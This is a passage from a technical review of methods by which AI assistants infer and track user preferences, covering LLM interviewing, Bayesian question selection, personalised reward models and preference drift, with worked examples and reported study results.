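Bayes' rule and the formulas for choosing questions work only with dimensions that someone has already listed. Suppose an assistant's list for flights contains fare, duration, stops and departure time, and a traveller needs to take a cello into the cabin. Only the most expensive of three flights allows it, so the traveller books that one. The assistant can explain the choice only in terms of its four dimensions, so it becomes more confident that the traveller doesn't mind high fares. It also has no reason to ask about the cello, because it scores questions only by how much the answers would reveal about the weights on those four dimensions.

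### Why a longer list is not enough

The designer could add instruments, pets, meals and hundreds of other dimensions, but each one is another possible explanation for every choice. Suppose that each weight has a normal prior with variance 1 and that two options differ by one unit on each of *d* dimensions. Even if the assistant somehow learns exactly how much better the user finds one option, the variance of each weight falls only to

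$$1-\frac{1}{d}$$

With four dimensions, this comparison removes a quarter of the variance. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from descriptions of 4,096 numbers per option, and with that many dimensions the comparison would remove 0.02%. A real choice gives even less information, because it shows which option the user prefers but not by how much.

The assistant could ask the user to list the dimensions that matter, but people overestimate how much of their preferences they can write down. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave people up to five minutes to describe the online articles they like to read. When participants rated how well they had covered their preferences on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.3, but it fell to 3.9 after they saw some real articles to judge. In another task, a participant wrote that an email address should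 end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

### An interview without a list

Li and colleagues propose having a language model interview the user, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model uses the conversation so far to write the question it predicts will be most informative. Later it predicts the user's judgements from the whole transcript. Nobody specifies any features, and the program stores no weights.

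The researchers tested GATE on three tasks with 388 people, using GPT-4 as both interviewer and predictor.

| Task | What participants judged | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending articles | Whether they would like to read an article | 16 |
| Moral reasoning | Whether stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in a given situation | 28 |
| Checking email addresses | Whether a string of characters looks like a valid address | 54 |

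GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes/no questions, and gave a third group invented cases to judge. For comparison, other participants wrote a description of their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, picked either at random or from 15 clusters for variety. Everyone had five minutes. The researchers then measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual judgements, and how quickly this improved over that time.

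Open questions beat all the alternatives to GATE for articles and email addresses, and matched written descriptions for moral reasoning. Much of the advantage was speed. By the end of the five minutes GATE was still generally ahead, but often not significantly. The result for email addresses is also weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4 did slightly worse there with written descriptions than with no information, and only the invented cases gave a significant improvement over no information.

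Participants found GATE about as mentally demanding as writing a description, or less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. They also said the questions raised issues they hadn't considered before, more often in the tasks about stolen bread and email addresses than in the one about articles. An interview can therefore help with the cello problem by bringing up a dimension that neither the designer nor the user had in mind.

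A question that raises a new issue might also change what the person wants. Li and colleagues compared the judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written descriptions of their preferences, and found no shift. But they compared the share of each group that answered yes to each test case, so they would have missed people whose answers changed in opposite directions.

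In a free interview, nothing tracks which of the user's preferences are still uncertain. When the researchers used Mixtral, an open model, as the interviewer, one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral's questions were then about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral's next question was whether running might build resilience for emergencies. A program that calculated information gain would have changed the subject much earlier, because its uncertainty about the user's interest in post-apocalyptic fiction would soon have been small.

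A transcript also doesn't give a likelihood for each answer. One participant said an email address doesn't have to contain a full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted an address that had one. GPT-4 correctly predicted this, but the newer GPT-4o took the earlier answer to mean that the participant would reject the address.

### Features from a language model, weights from a program

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work between a language model and a Bayesian program. Their system, OPEN, recommends news articles in six steps:

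1. GPT-4 reads a description of the domain and proposes ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. It also ranks them by importance.
2. The program gives every weight a normal prior centred on zero, with a wider spread for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers every comparison between two options that have two features each, 990 in all, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
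4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The program updates its beliefs with a softmax likelihood. It tracks a sample of possible users instead of the full posterior.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 scores them on the ten features and the program applies the weights.

About 40 people tested each combination of questioner and predictor. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's accuracy improved more over the five minutes than any other combination's. Given the same questions and answers, the program predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. The comparisons the program chose also worked better than those GPT-4 chose.

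Results were also much worse without the language model's wording, when people saw the comparisons as bare lists of features and had to interpret them on their own. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

These results come from a 2024 model, and a newer one would probably predict more from the same answers. Still, they are consistent with the later finding by Qiu and colleagues that Gemma did best when a program both inferred the preferences and made the choice.

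Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly, partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers replaced its learned weights with a ranking. So even a user who can name the right dimensions may not be able to give an assistant the information it needs to make trade-offs.

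OPEN's main limitation is that GPT-4 fixes the ten features before the user has said anything, so a cellist would get the same list as everyone else. Handa and colleagues suggest that a future version could look for new features when the program's uncertainty rises. That would not have helped in the cello example, where the assistant became more certain of the wrong explanation. Failed predictions are a better warning. If an assistant gives 90% to each of ten predictions, its beliefs are accurate and the user's choices are independent, then five or fewer predictions will come true only about 0.2% of the time. A result that poor may just mean that the user chooses less reliably than the model assumes, but a missing dimension is one of the first things to check for.

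### Training a model to ask

GATE and OPEN prompt a language model to ask good questions. Montazeralghaem and colleagues instead train a model to ask them, using the film profiles described earlier. A large model, Gemini 2.0, sorts the entries in a profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. They then delete the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. In one example, they first delete the limited interest in animated musical dramas, then the three favourite directors.

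Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the shortened profile with the question that would recover the missing entry. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, trains on these pairs and learns to ask about genres before directors when the profile is empty. A second copy of Gemma learns to play the user and says "I don't know" when the profile has no answer. In the reported results, the trained questioner recovers more of the simulated users' profiles and moves from general questions to specific ones.

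This order makes for a natural conversation, but it differs from an order based on information gain. A general question, such as one about genre, teaches the assistant little if nearly everyone gives the same answer. The training also counts recovering any profile entry as a success, whether or not it would change a recommendation. Another language model wrote the profiles from people's past ratings, so the training questions will seldom cover a concern that didn't affect those ratings.

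### When asking makes the answer worse

*PrefDisco* tests whether language models can find the relevant dimensions without such training. It uses 100 fictional people invented by language models, each with an age, occupation, personality and areas of expertise. It takes 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and assigns ten people to each problem. For each of these 10,000 pairs, a language model writes a profile of relevant attributes, preferred values and weights.

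A judge, GPT-4.1, then marks each answer from 1 to 5 on every relevant attribute. The overall score *S* is the average of the marks *g_j*, weighted by importance:

$$S=\sum_j w_j\,g_j$$

Each model answers under three conditions: it sees only the problem, it can first ask up to five questions of a simulated user who volunteers nothing, or it receives the user's full profile. The results use the scale from the CAPE tests, where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written from the full profile scores 100.

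A negative number means that the answer suited the user less well than a generic one. The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the ten sets of problems. Of the 210 resulting averages, 61 (29%) were negative. The paper describes this as 29% of attempts at personalisation, but the 29% is a share of averages over many users, so the share of individual conversations that went badly could be higher or lower. The best average was only about 40% of the possible improvement.

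Asking questions first can lower a model's score, as it did for one of the invented people, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi. She wants help with a problem about percentages, and her profile lists 23 attributes. Without asking anything, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a generic step-by-step solution that scored 2.82. It got full marks on six attributes, including depth of explanation and clear steps, and the lowest mark on ten, including pictures and gardening analogies.

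The researchers attribute such failures to over-correction, in which a model changes parts of its answer that were already good. The weights in this profile show how easily that can happen. Suppose a question reveals that the woman likes gardening analogies, and a new answer raises the mark for them from 1 to 5. Her score rises by 0.17. But if the gardening story also lowers the marks for depth, clear steps and practical logic from 5 to 3, her score drops by 0.33, leaving it lower overall even though she answered truthfully and the model used her answer.

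The models also averaged only 1.48 questions when they could have asked five. Even five perfect questions about this woman's most important attributes would cover only 27% of the weight in her profile. The assistant has to infer the rest, which is why CAPE, tested on the same benchmark, relies on correlations learned from other users.

Asking more questions does not always help, however. Overall, models that asked more tended to do better, with a correlation of about 0.45. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more improved the fit on social reasoning and reduced it on mathematics and science. Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences,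 since it occurred even when the models knew them all. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics problems has made models rely on a few standard ways of solving them, but they didn't test this.

Language models wrote the benchmark's profiles, played the users and marked the answers. Three human annotators agreed only moderately about which attributes were relevant to a problem. The flower arranger's profile rates 18 of its 23 attributes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for importance, and few real people would care so much about so many aspects of one maths problem. The results also come from models that their developers have since replaced. But the risk of over-correction doesn't depend on these details, because any assistant can do harm if it acts on the one preference it has just discovered and neglects those that its usual answer already satisfied.

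### Showing people what the assistant inferred

Wojtowicz and colleagues get their 10 or 15 named dimensions from a language model's reasons for choosing one option over another. Each dimension has a description of both ends, so privacy, for example, runs from public exposure to keeping personal matters private. The language model then compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model converts these comparisons into scores. Finally, the program learns to calculate the scores from the 4,096 numbers that describe an option, so it can score new options on the same dimensions.

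The two experiments covered moral dilemmas and films, and each participant made 20 choices. Some participants only made choices. For others, the program also displayed three of its inferences about them after each choice, such as that they like emotional films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model hadn't seen.

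| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Also letting people adjust the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections improved the predictions in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which involved keeping or removing inferences about films, the predictions got worse by 0.7 points, but the difference was not significant. Corrections helped most after only a few choices and helped less as the number of choices grew.

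Ten random dimensions are a weak baseline, so the researchers also tested the ten directions along which the options vary most. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds these without a language model. They predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions for films, and somewhat less well for moral dilemmas. For films, the main benefit of the names was therefore that people could read the inferences and dispute them.

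People liked being able to make corrections. In all four cases they preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, even for films in the keep-or-remove group, where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, because people may simply recognise their own edits.

The method needs a collection of options in advance, and it finds one set of dimensions for each domain, so every user starts with the same ones. It also seems to work less well for an assistant's own answers than for films or wine. Ten or 15 dimensions captured about 15% to 17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, but 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among answers from language models, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could have captured. Some of the missing variation may be irrelevant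 to what people want, but there is little reason here to think that a short list covers the ways answers can please or annoy someone.

### Preferences as rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that represents a user's preferences as a short list of rules in ordinary language. CLIPR starts with example requests and possible responses, but isn't told which responses the user prefers. It uses a language model to identify how the responses differ and to ask the user about any differences the conversation hasn't settled. If one example offers iced tea, water and hot coffee, the model can identify temperature and caffeine as differences. CLIPR stops asking when the model judges that it has enough information, or when it reaches a limit, and then writes the rules.

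CLIPR then uses the rules to make decisions, and the user accepts each one or names a better option. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, the language model checks the rules for gaps and may generate another question for the user. The program accepts revised rules only if they perform at least as well as the current ones on decisions the user has already judged. This protects good rules from one careless answer, but the check is weak when a revision affects few of those earlier decisions.

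On three datasets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR picked the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 64%, 34% and 60% for GATE and 50%, 28% and 31% for a model with no information about the user. On the first dataset, a prompt containing examples with the correct answers did almost as well as CLIPR (both round to 83%). CLIPR's results varied a lot between language models. CLIPR used up to 96% fewer language model calls than methods that learn from continual feedback, and rules written by one model worked for others. In these tests, the user's feedback came from the datasets' labels. Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people, in which CLIPR outperformed the alternatives and participants rated it as less effort than continual feedback.

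Rules can easily express some preferences, such as "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch", which combines two dimensions and would need an interaction term in a weighted sum. But turning a conversation into rules also loses information. In an excerpt from the user study, the person had said to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, so the rule would wrongly exclude a coffee if they finished lunch at one. They also said they liked sweet things and preferred fruit to chips, but the snack rule only covers preferring healthier options. An assistant that kept only the rules would have no record that these details were missing.

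The rules also have no weights or probabilities. If the only cold drink available is very sweet and the only unsweetened one is hot, two of this person's rules conflict, and the language model has to choose between them without information about which matters more. The system assumes that preferences stay stable, and it attributes a fall in accuracy to mistakes in the original rules rather than to a change in preferences.

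### Coverage against calibrated uncertainty

A user model has good coverage if it can represent whatever turns out to matter to the user. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A transcript or a list of rules can include the cello as soon as the traveller mentions it, but neither shows how much extra the traveller would pay to bring it. OPEN can estimate such trade-offs and the uncertainty in them, but only for its ten features.

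Asking a language model for probabilities only partly solves this problem. In pilot tests of GATE, GPT-4 sometimes predicted the same answer for every test case when it had to answer yes or no. Li and colleagues therefore asked it for probabilities, but suspected these were poorly calibrated.

A posterior over a fixed list of dimensions can be confident and wrong, as the cello example showed. For a single recommendation that the user will check, covering the relevant dimensions probably matters more than calibration, because the user can easily correct a poor trade-off but may not notice that the assistant ignored something important. An assistant that must decide whether to ask the user or act also needs calibrated probabilities, because the expected value of information depends on them.

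The two approaches can be combined by using open questions to find the dimensions and comparisons to measure their weights. Handa and colleagues found that open questions drew out far more information than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions, but their Bayesian program couldn't use the answers. QuickLAP's method might overcome this limitation, since it turns remarks into changes in the weights, each with a measure of confidence.

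The assistant must still decide when to ask about needs that aren't on its list, and a designer can roughly estimate the value of asking. In the earlier example, the right flight was better than the wrong one by 0.3. Suppose that one traveller in five has an unlisted need that would change the booking, and that the question "Does anything else matter for this trip?" reveals it half the time. The question is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. That is a third of the value of the question about price and duration, but the question is still worth asking if the inconvenience to the traveller is less than 0.03. For a cellist who would be turned away at the gate, the loss from a wrong booking is much greater than 0.3, so the question is worth more. The designer would have to estimate the one-in-five figure from other users, by counting how often they brought up something that the assistant had no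 dimension for, because the posterior gives unlisted needs no probability.

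## Building a user model from interaction history

An assistant that has worked with someone for a year has a record of their bookings, conversations, edited drafts and ignored suggestions. It can learn from this record without asking them anything. Other people's records can provide a prior for a new user.

A developer can store information from a user's history as a hidden vector like CAPE's or as a written profile, or keep the history itself for a language model to reread when needed. These options differ in how much data they require, whether the user can check them, and whether they record how unsure the assistant should be about the user.

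### What pooling does to a single reward model

A single reward model favours the majority. When opposing tastes are evenly balanced, it can score a formal answer and a casual one about equally and satisfy nobody, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as who is judging. It proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model, fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

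In an invented example, 60% of users like brief answers best, then standard ones, then long ones. The other 40% like standard answers best, then long ones, then brief ones.

| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against standard | Wins against long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Standard | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will rank the standard answer first, although most users prefer the brief one. Without long answers in the data, it would have ranked the brief answer first. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which other answers people happened to compare.

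The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

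Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The comparisons do give the correct ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but that condition fails here because the Pell Grant matters far more to some students than to others.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text could explain 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the model had detected the hidden disagreement. However, the spread of scores describes disagreement across the population, so it doesn't shrink as one user makes more choices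 or show which side that user is on.

### A hidden vector for each user

Variational preference learning (VPL) tries to infer the hidden context. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each user by a hidden vector *z* and train two networks together:

1. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and returns a normal distribution over *z*.
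2. The program draws a value of *z* from this distribution.
3. A decoder, which is the reward model, scores answers using both their text and *z*.
4. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into probabilities for the user's choices.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big]-c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\text{comparisons})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

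The first term is high when *z* helps to predict the user's choices. In the second, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution *q* is from the prior *p*, and *c* sets the weight of this distance. Calculating the exact posterior would require a sum over all possible vectors, so the encoder learns to compute an approximation, *q*, from the user's comparisons.

The prior over *z* is the same simple normal distribution for everyone. The program uses population data to learn how to interpret *z*. If most people in the training data like detailed answers, the decoder can assign that preference to most vectors that are likely under the prior.

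Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, with at most eight comparisons from each. These are the results for reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

| Simulated users | Accuracy of a single reward model | Accuracy of VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Two rankings of pets, only the pairs in dispute | 63% | 100% |
| Two types, who value helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 75% |
| Four types, who each value a different quality | 53% | 61% |

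The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the types agreed, so the single model had little chance of doing well in the second and third tests. The drop from 75% to 61% is more informative, because real people don't fall into just two or four types.

Since the encoder returns a distribution, VPL can choose questions by information gain. In a simulated robot task, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. The learned rewards were much larger for some vectors than for others. To put all users on a common scale from 0 to 1, Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others.

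Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL is also prone to *posterior collapse*, in which the decoder learns to ignore *z* and the posterior contains no information about the user. The KL term is zero when the encoder returns the prior for everyone, so training can settle on this solution if the decoder predicts choices well enough from the text alone. VPL then acts as a single reward model for all users, and its posterior for each user stays at the prior whatever that person chooses.

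Poddar and colleagues reported that their two types of user formed separate clusters, but Kim and Kim found that the types merged into one cluster on the same kind of data. More powerful decoders may make this collapse more likely. On the simple pets data, it happened with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but not with one with 3 billion.

Developers can check for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. If VPL has collapsed, the encoder gives both users the same distribution for *z*, whereas a working encoder gives them opposite means and the same variance. Kim and Kim train the encoder to produce these opposite means and equal variances, and they reduce the influence of *z* on the reward when the evidence about a user is weak. They report less collapse and better predictions.

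### Weights on shared reward functions

Reward factorisation is a simpler approach that goes back to the weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_k w_{uk}\,r_k(x,y)$$

Here *x* is a request and *y* is an answer. The functions r_k are the same for everyone, and the program learns them from many users' choices. Only the weights w_uk are specific to user *u*. A designer doesn't have to name preference dimensions in advance, and the program has to learn only a few numbers for each new user.

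In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. They tested their method on simulated users, on workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and on PRISM, the conversation dataset that Chen and colleagues also analysed. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of people not in its training data.

| Data | Examples from each new user | Single reward model | VPL | LoRe |
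|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Surprisingly, LoRe gained ten points on PRISM from four examples per person but only 2.4 points on Reddit from 50. PRISM has far more users to learn from, and its participants may differ more. But Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions on PRISM by at most 0.13 points. The two studies used different features and different test choices, so their results don't directly conflict. Giving each new user someone else's weights would be a useful check. If accuracy stayed near 71%, most of LoRe's gain on PRISM wouldn't be personal.

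Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow negative weights and choose which comparisons to show a new user. Their method, PReF, needs 10 to 20 answers. A simplified calculation shows why four would leave a lot of doubt. Let φ_s be the difference between the two answers in comparison *s* on each shared function, and *p_s* the predicted probability of the user's choice. PReF keeps track of the matrix

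$$H=b\,I+\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^{\top}$$

The first part comes from a penalty on large weights, equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero with precision *b*. The inverse of *H* is roughly the posterior covariance of the weights. Suppose there is only one weight, *b* is 1 and the answers always differ by one unit. Each comparison then adds *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25, to the precision. The variance therefore falls from 1 to no less than 0.5 after four comparisons and about 0.17 after 20. Learning is slower with several weights or answers that differ less.

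PReF uses *H* to find the combination of weights it is least sure about, then has a language model write two answers that differ in that respect. In tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. CAPE gained much less from choosing its questions, perhaps because it has to pick from a fixed list of criteria, whereas PReF can have new answers written for each comparison.

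Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. After each had made 15 comparisons, they preferred PReF's personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The shared functions came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people. But the study compared personalised answers only with default ones. If most volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o's, shortening the answers for everyone might have done nearly as well.

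On simulated users, PReF and VPL scored about the same after five answers, at 77% and 78%. After 20 answers, PReF had reached 85%, while VPL had levelled off at 80%. The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as prediction accuracy in another. Bose and colleagues likewise found that VPL's hidden vectors hardly changed as a new user supplied more examples. VPL's encoder has to have learned in advance how to interpret a longer history, whereas PReF and LoRe refit the weights each time, so every extra choice affects them.

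The division into weights and functions isn't unique. If the program doubles every function and halves every weight, the scores stay the same. It can also mix the functions together and adjust the weights to match without changing any prediction. A learned function therefore doesn't have to mean anything to a user. GPT-4 found sensible labels for some of PReF's functions, such as "Informal vs. Formal", but the researchers had built their simulated users from traits of this kind.

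### Describing a writer in words

A written profile avoids this problem because the user can read it, but it is hard to make specific. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, observe that language models often infer generic descriptions of what a person wants. A profile such as "clear and polite" fits almost every writer, so it hardly helps an assistant write like a particular user.

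PROSE, a 2025 method, infers a description of a user's preferences from samples of their writing, refines it over several rounds, and checks each preference against other samples. A writing assistant then follows the description. On summaries and emails, PROSE improved the assistant's writing by 33% over CIPHER, an earlier method that also infers written preferences.

Bayes' rule shows why the checking matters. As an invented example, suppose a language model reads one email and notices a possible habit, such as opening without a greeting. Before counting that email as evidence, the probability that the habit is real is 10%. A real habit appears in 80% of a person's emails, and a false one appears by chance in 20%. The first email raises the probability to 31%, and two more emails showing the habit raise it to 88%. This calculation treats the emails as independent evidence. If all three went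 to the same close colleague, they may show only how the user writes to that colleague.

A related method from the same group, *PREDICT*, also splits each inferred preference into parts before checking it. If an email is short but cool, the method can then keep "short" and reject only "warm", instead of rejecting "short and warm" as a whole. PREDICT beat earlier methods by 41% on a set of writing tasks and by 66% in a simple grid world.

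People can also write their own profiles. Each PRISM participant wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave these instructions to a language model, its answers beat non-personalised ones 62% of the time, while PReF's answers won 77% of the time after five comparisons. However, a language model judged the answers and had also supplied many of the preferences in this version of the data, so the test may understate the value of what people wrote about themselves.

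### Keeping the history itself

An assistant can also store past interactions in full and put all of them, or a few retrieved by search, in the language model's prompt. This keeps details that a profile would leave out. The results then depend on how well the model interprets the interactions, which the smaller models without further training did badly in the flight task.

Retrieval adds sampling error. Suppose a traveller has chosen an aisle seat on 70 of 100 flights. If the assistant retrieves five of these bookings at random, there is about a 16% chance that most of them will show a different seat. The full record leaves almost no doubt that the traveller usually chooses the aisle, and a program could store it as two numbers.

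Retrieval and written preferences can work together, because examples show details that a description leaves out. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that adding PROSE's descriptions to examples in the prompt improved results by up to 9% over the examples alone.

The ways of storing a history differ most in how they treat uncertainty:

| What the assistant stores | Uncertainty it records | Can the user read it? |
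|---|---|---|
| A distribution over a hidden vector (VPL) | An approximate posterior, which is worthless after a collapse | No |
| Weights on shared functions (LoRe) | None, only a best estimate | Only if the functions have clear labels |
| The same, with the matrix *H* (PReF) | An approximate range for the weights, used to choose questions | Only if the functions have clear labels |
| A written profile (PROSE) | None, unless each statement has a probability | Yes |
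| Past interactions | None, so the language model has to judge it each time | Yes, but there may be thousands |

PReF comes closest to a Bayesian user model that a developer could easily maintain. It calculates what a normal approximation to the posterior requires, although it predicts from the best estimate alone. A written profile could include a probability with each statement, but the developer would have to check those probabilities against the user's later behaviour.

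### Learning from 1,000 simulated people

Few developers have long histories from many real users, and collecting them raises privacy problems. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the population's preferences from simulated people instead. They studied proactive assistants, which offer help without being asked and so have to judge when an interruption is welcome.

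The dataset is based on 1,000 fictional adults from a collection built on US census statistics. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each person and responded as that person to the assistant's suggestions. It explained each reaction using five preference dimensions: timing, priorities among tasks, how much the assistant may do without asking, communication style, and adaptation to the situation. This produced about 100,000 training examples. Five human raters judged 67% of a sample usable and another 25% borderline.

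A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these examples. For each user, the system stores a direction and a strength for each of the five dimensions and adds these to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. This technique, called activation steering, changes the model's behaviour without retraining it and can run on a phone. When a user rejects or ignores a suggestion, the strength increases. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this rule doesn't distinguish users who ignore a suggestion because they dislike it from those who are only busy.

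Training on the simulated population made a large difference in simulation. The table shows how often the assistant was right to speak or stay silent and how simulated users rated its help.

| Assistant | Correct timing | Quality rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 14% | 0.80 |
| Trained only to imitate good responses | 39% | 0.86 |
| Also trained to recognise the preference dimensions | 82% | 0.92 |

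Adapting to individual users added much less. In types of activity absent from the training data, steering improved timing by ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and did not change the quality rating. In familiar activities, retrieving each user's five most relevant recent interactions lowered the rating by 0.08, which was statistically significant. As with CAPE, most of the benefit came from knowledge of the user population.

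Increasing the population from 10 personas to 100 improved the results, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 did not. Xuan and colleagues suspect that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences the model had already seen. If so, a developer would gain more from 100 personas with distinct preferences than from 1,000 with similar ones.

The results also depended heavily on which language model simulated the user. The trained assistant's timing was right 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, which had also generated the training data, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. These differences are too large for any of the figures to be used to estimate how well the assistant would do with people.

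Xuan and colleagues ran two studies with 34 people. In one, participants read short stories about everyday situations and chose between a personalised response and an ordinary one, picking the personalised response 62% of the time. But the system had personalised it for a fictional person the participants knew nothing about, so their choices can't show that it suited that person. At most, they show that the trained assistant gave better responses in general.

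The other study did involve the participants' own preferences. Each person reacted to ten suggestions from an assistant, which adapted to feedback for some participants and stayed fixed for others. The adaptive assistant received higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, but each group had only about 11 people, and the researchers treat the result as descriptive.

### When preferences change

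A long history contains old evidence. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats θ as fixed, so a booking from five years ago counts as much as one from last week. A designer can instead add a transition model, which describes how preferences may change from one period to the next:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mu+a\,(\theta_t-\mu)+\text{noise}$$

Here μ (mu) is the population average, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how persistent an individual's tastes are. Before processing each new piece of evidence, the program moves its estimate slightly towards the average and increases its uncertainty.

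Suppose *a* is 0.95 per month and the noise keeps a weight's variance across the population at 1. The assistant estimates that a traveller's weight is 1 above average, with a variance of 0.1. If the traveller then books nothing for a year, the estimate falls to 0.54 above average and the variance rises to 0.74. The estimate is still a reasonable guess, but it is now uncertain enough that the assistant has good reason to ask the traveller.

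A simpler method is to discount old evidence. Suppose an assistant is working out which of two profiles fits a traveller, and each booking multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of one of them. The traveller makes 20 bookings that fit the first profile, then changes and makes only bookings that fit the second. With ordinary updating, it takes 20 new bookings to bring the odds back to even. If the assistant multiplies the logarithm of the old odds by 0.9 before each update, six are enough, and a seventh makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the second profile.

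The disadvantage of discounting is that it also reduces the weight of old evidence that is still accurate. With a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant can never be more certain than ten undiscounted bookings would make it, even about a traveller whose tastes haven't changed in 20 years. A designer can discount evidence more slowly for preferences that tend to last, such as a dislike of early mornings.

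Xuan and colleagues' assistant uses a similar rule. An adjustment weakens when no recent feedback supports it, and the assistant drifts back towards its default behaviour. But the system stores no variance, so a weak adjustment could reflect either a mild preference or a strong one that nobody has mentioned for months. A Bayesian user model would distinguish them by recording low uncertainty for the mild preference and high uncertainty for the strong but old one.

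### A new taste or a new situation

It is harder to tell whether a preference has changed at all. Suppose a traveller who has taken nonstop flights for two years books three cheap flights with stops. They may now care more about money, or their employer may have paid for the earlier flights while they are paying for these themselves. A model with drifting weights explains the bookings by changing θ, while a model with context-dependent weights keeps θ fixed and adds an adjustment for trips the traveller pays for. Both models can fit the booking history equally well.

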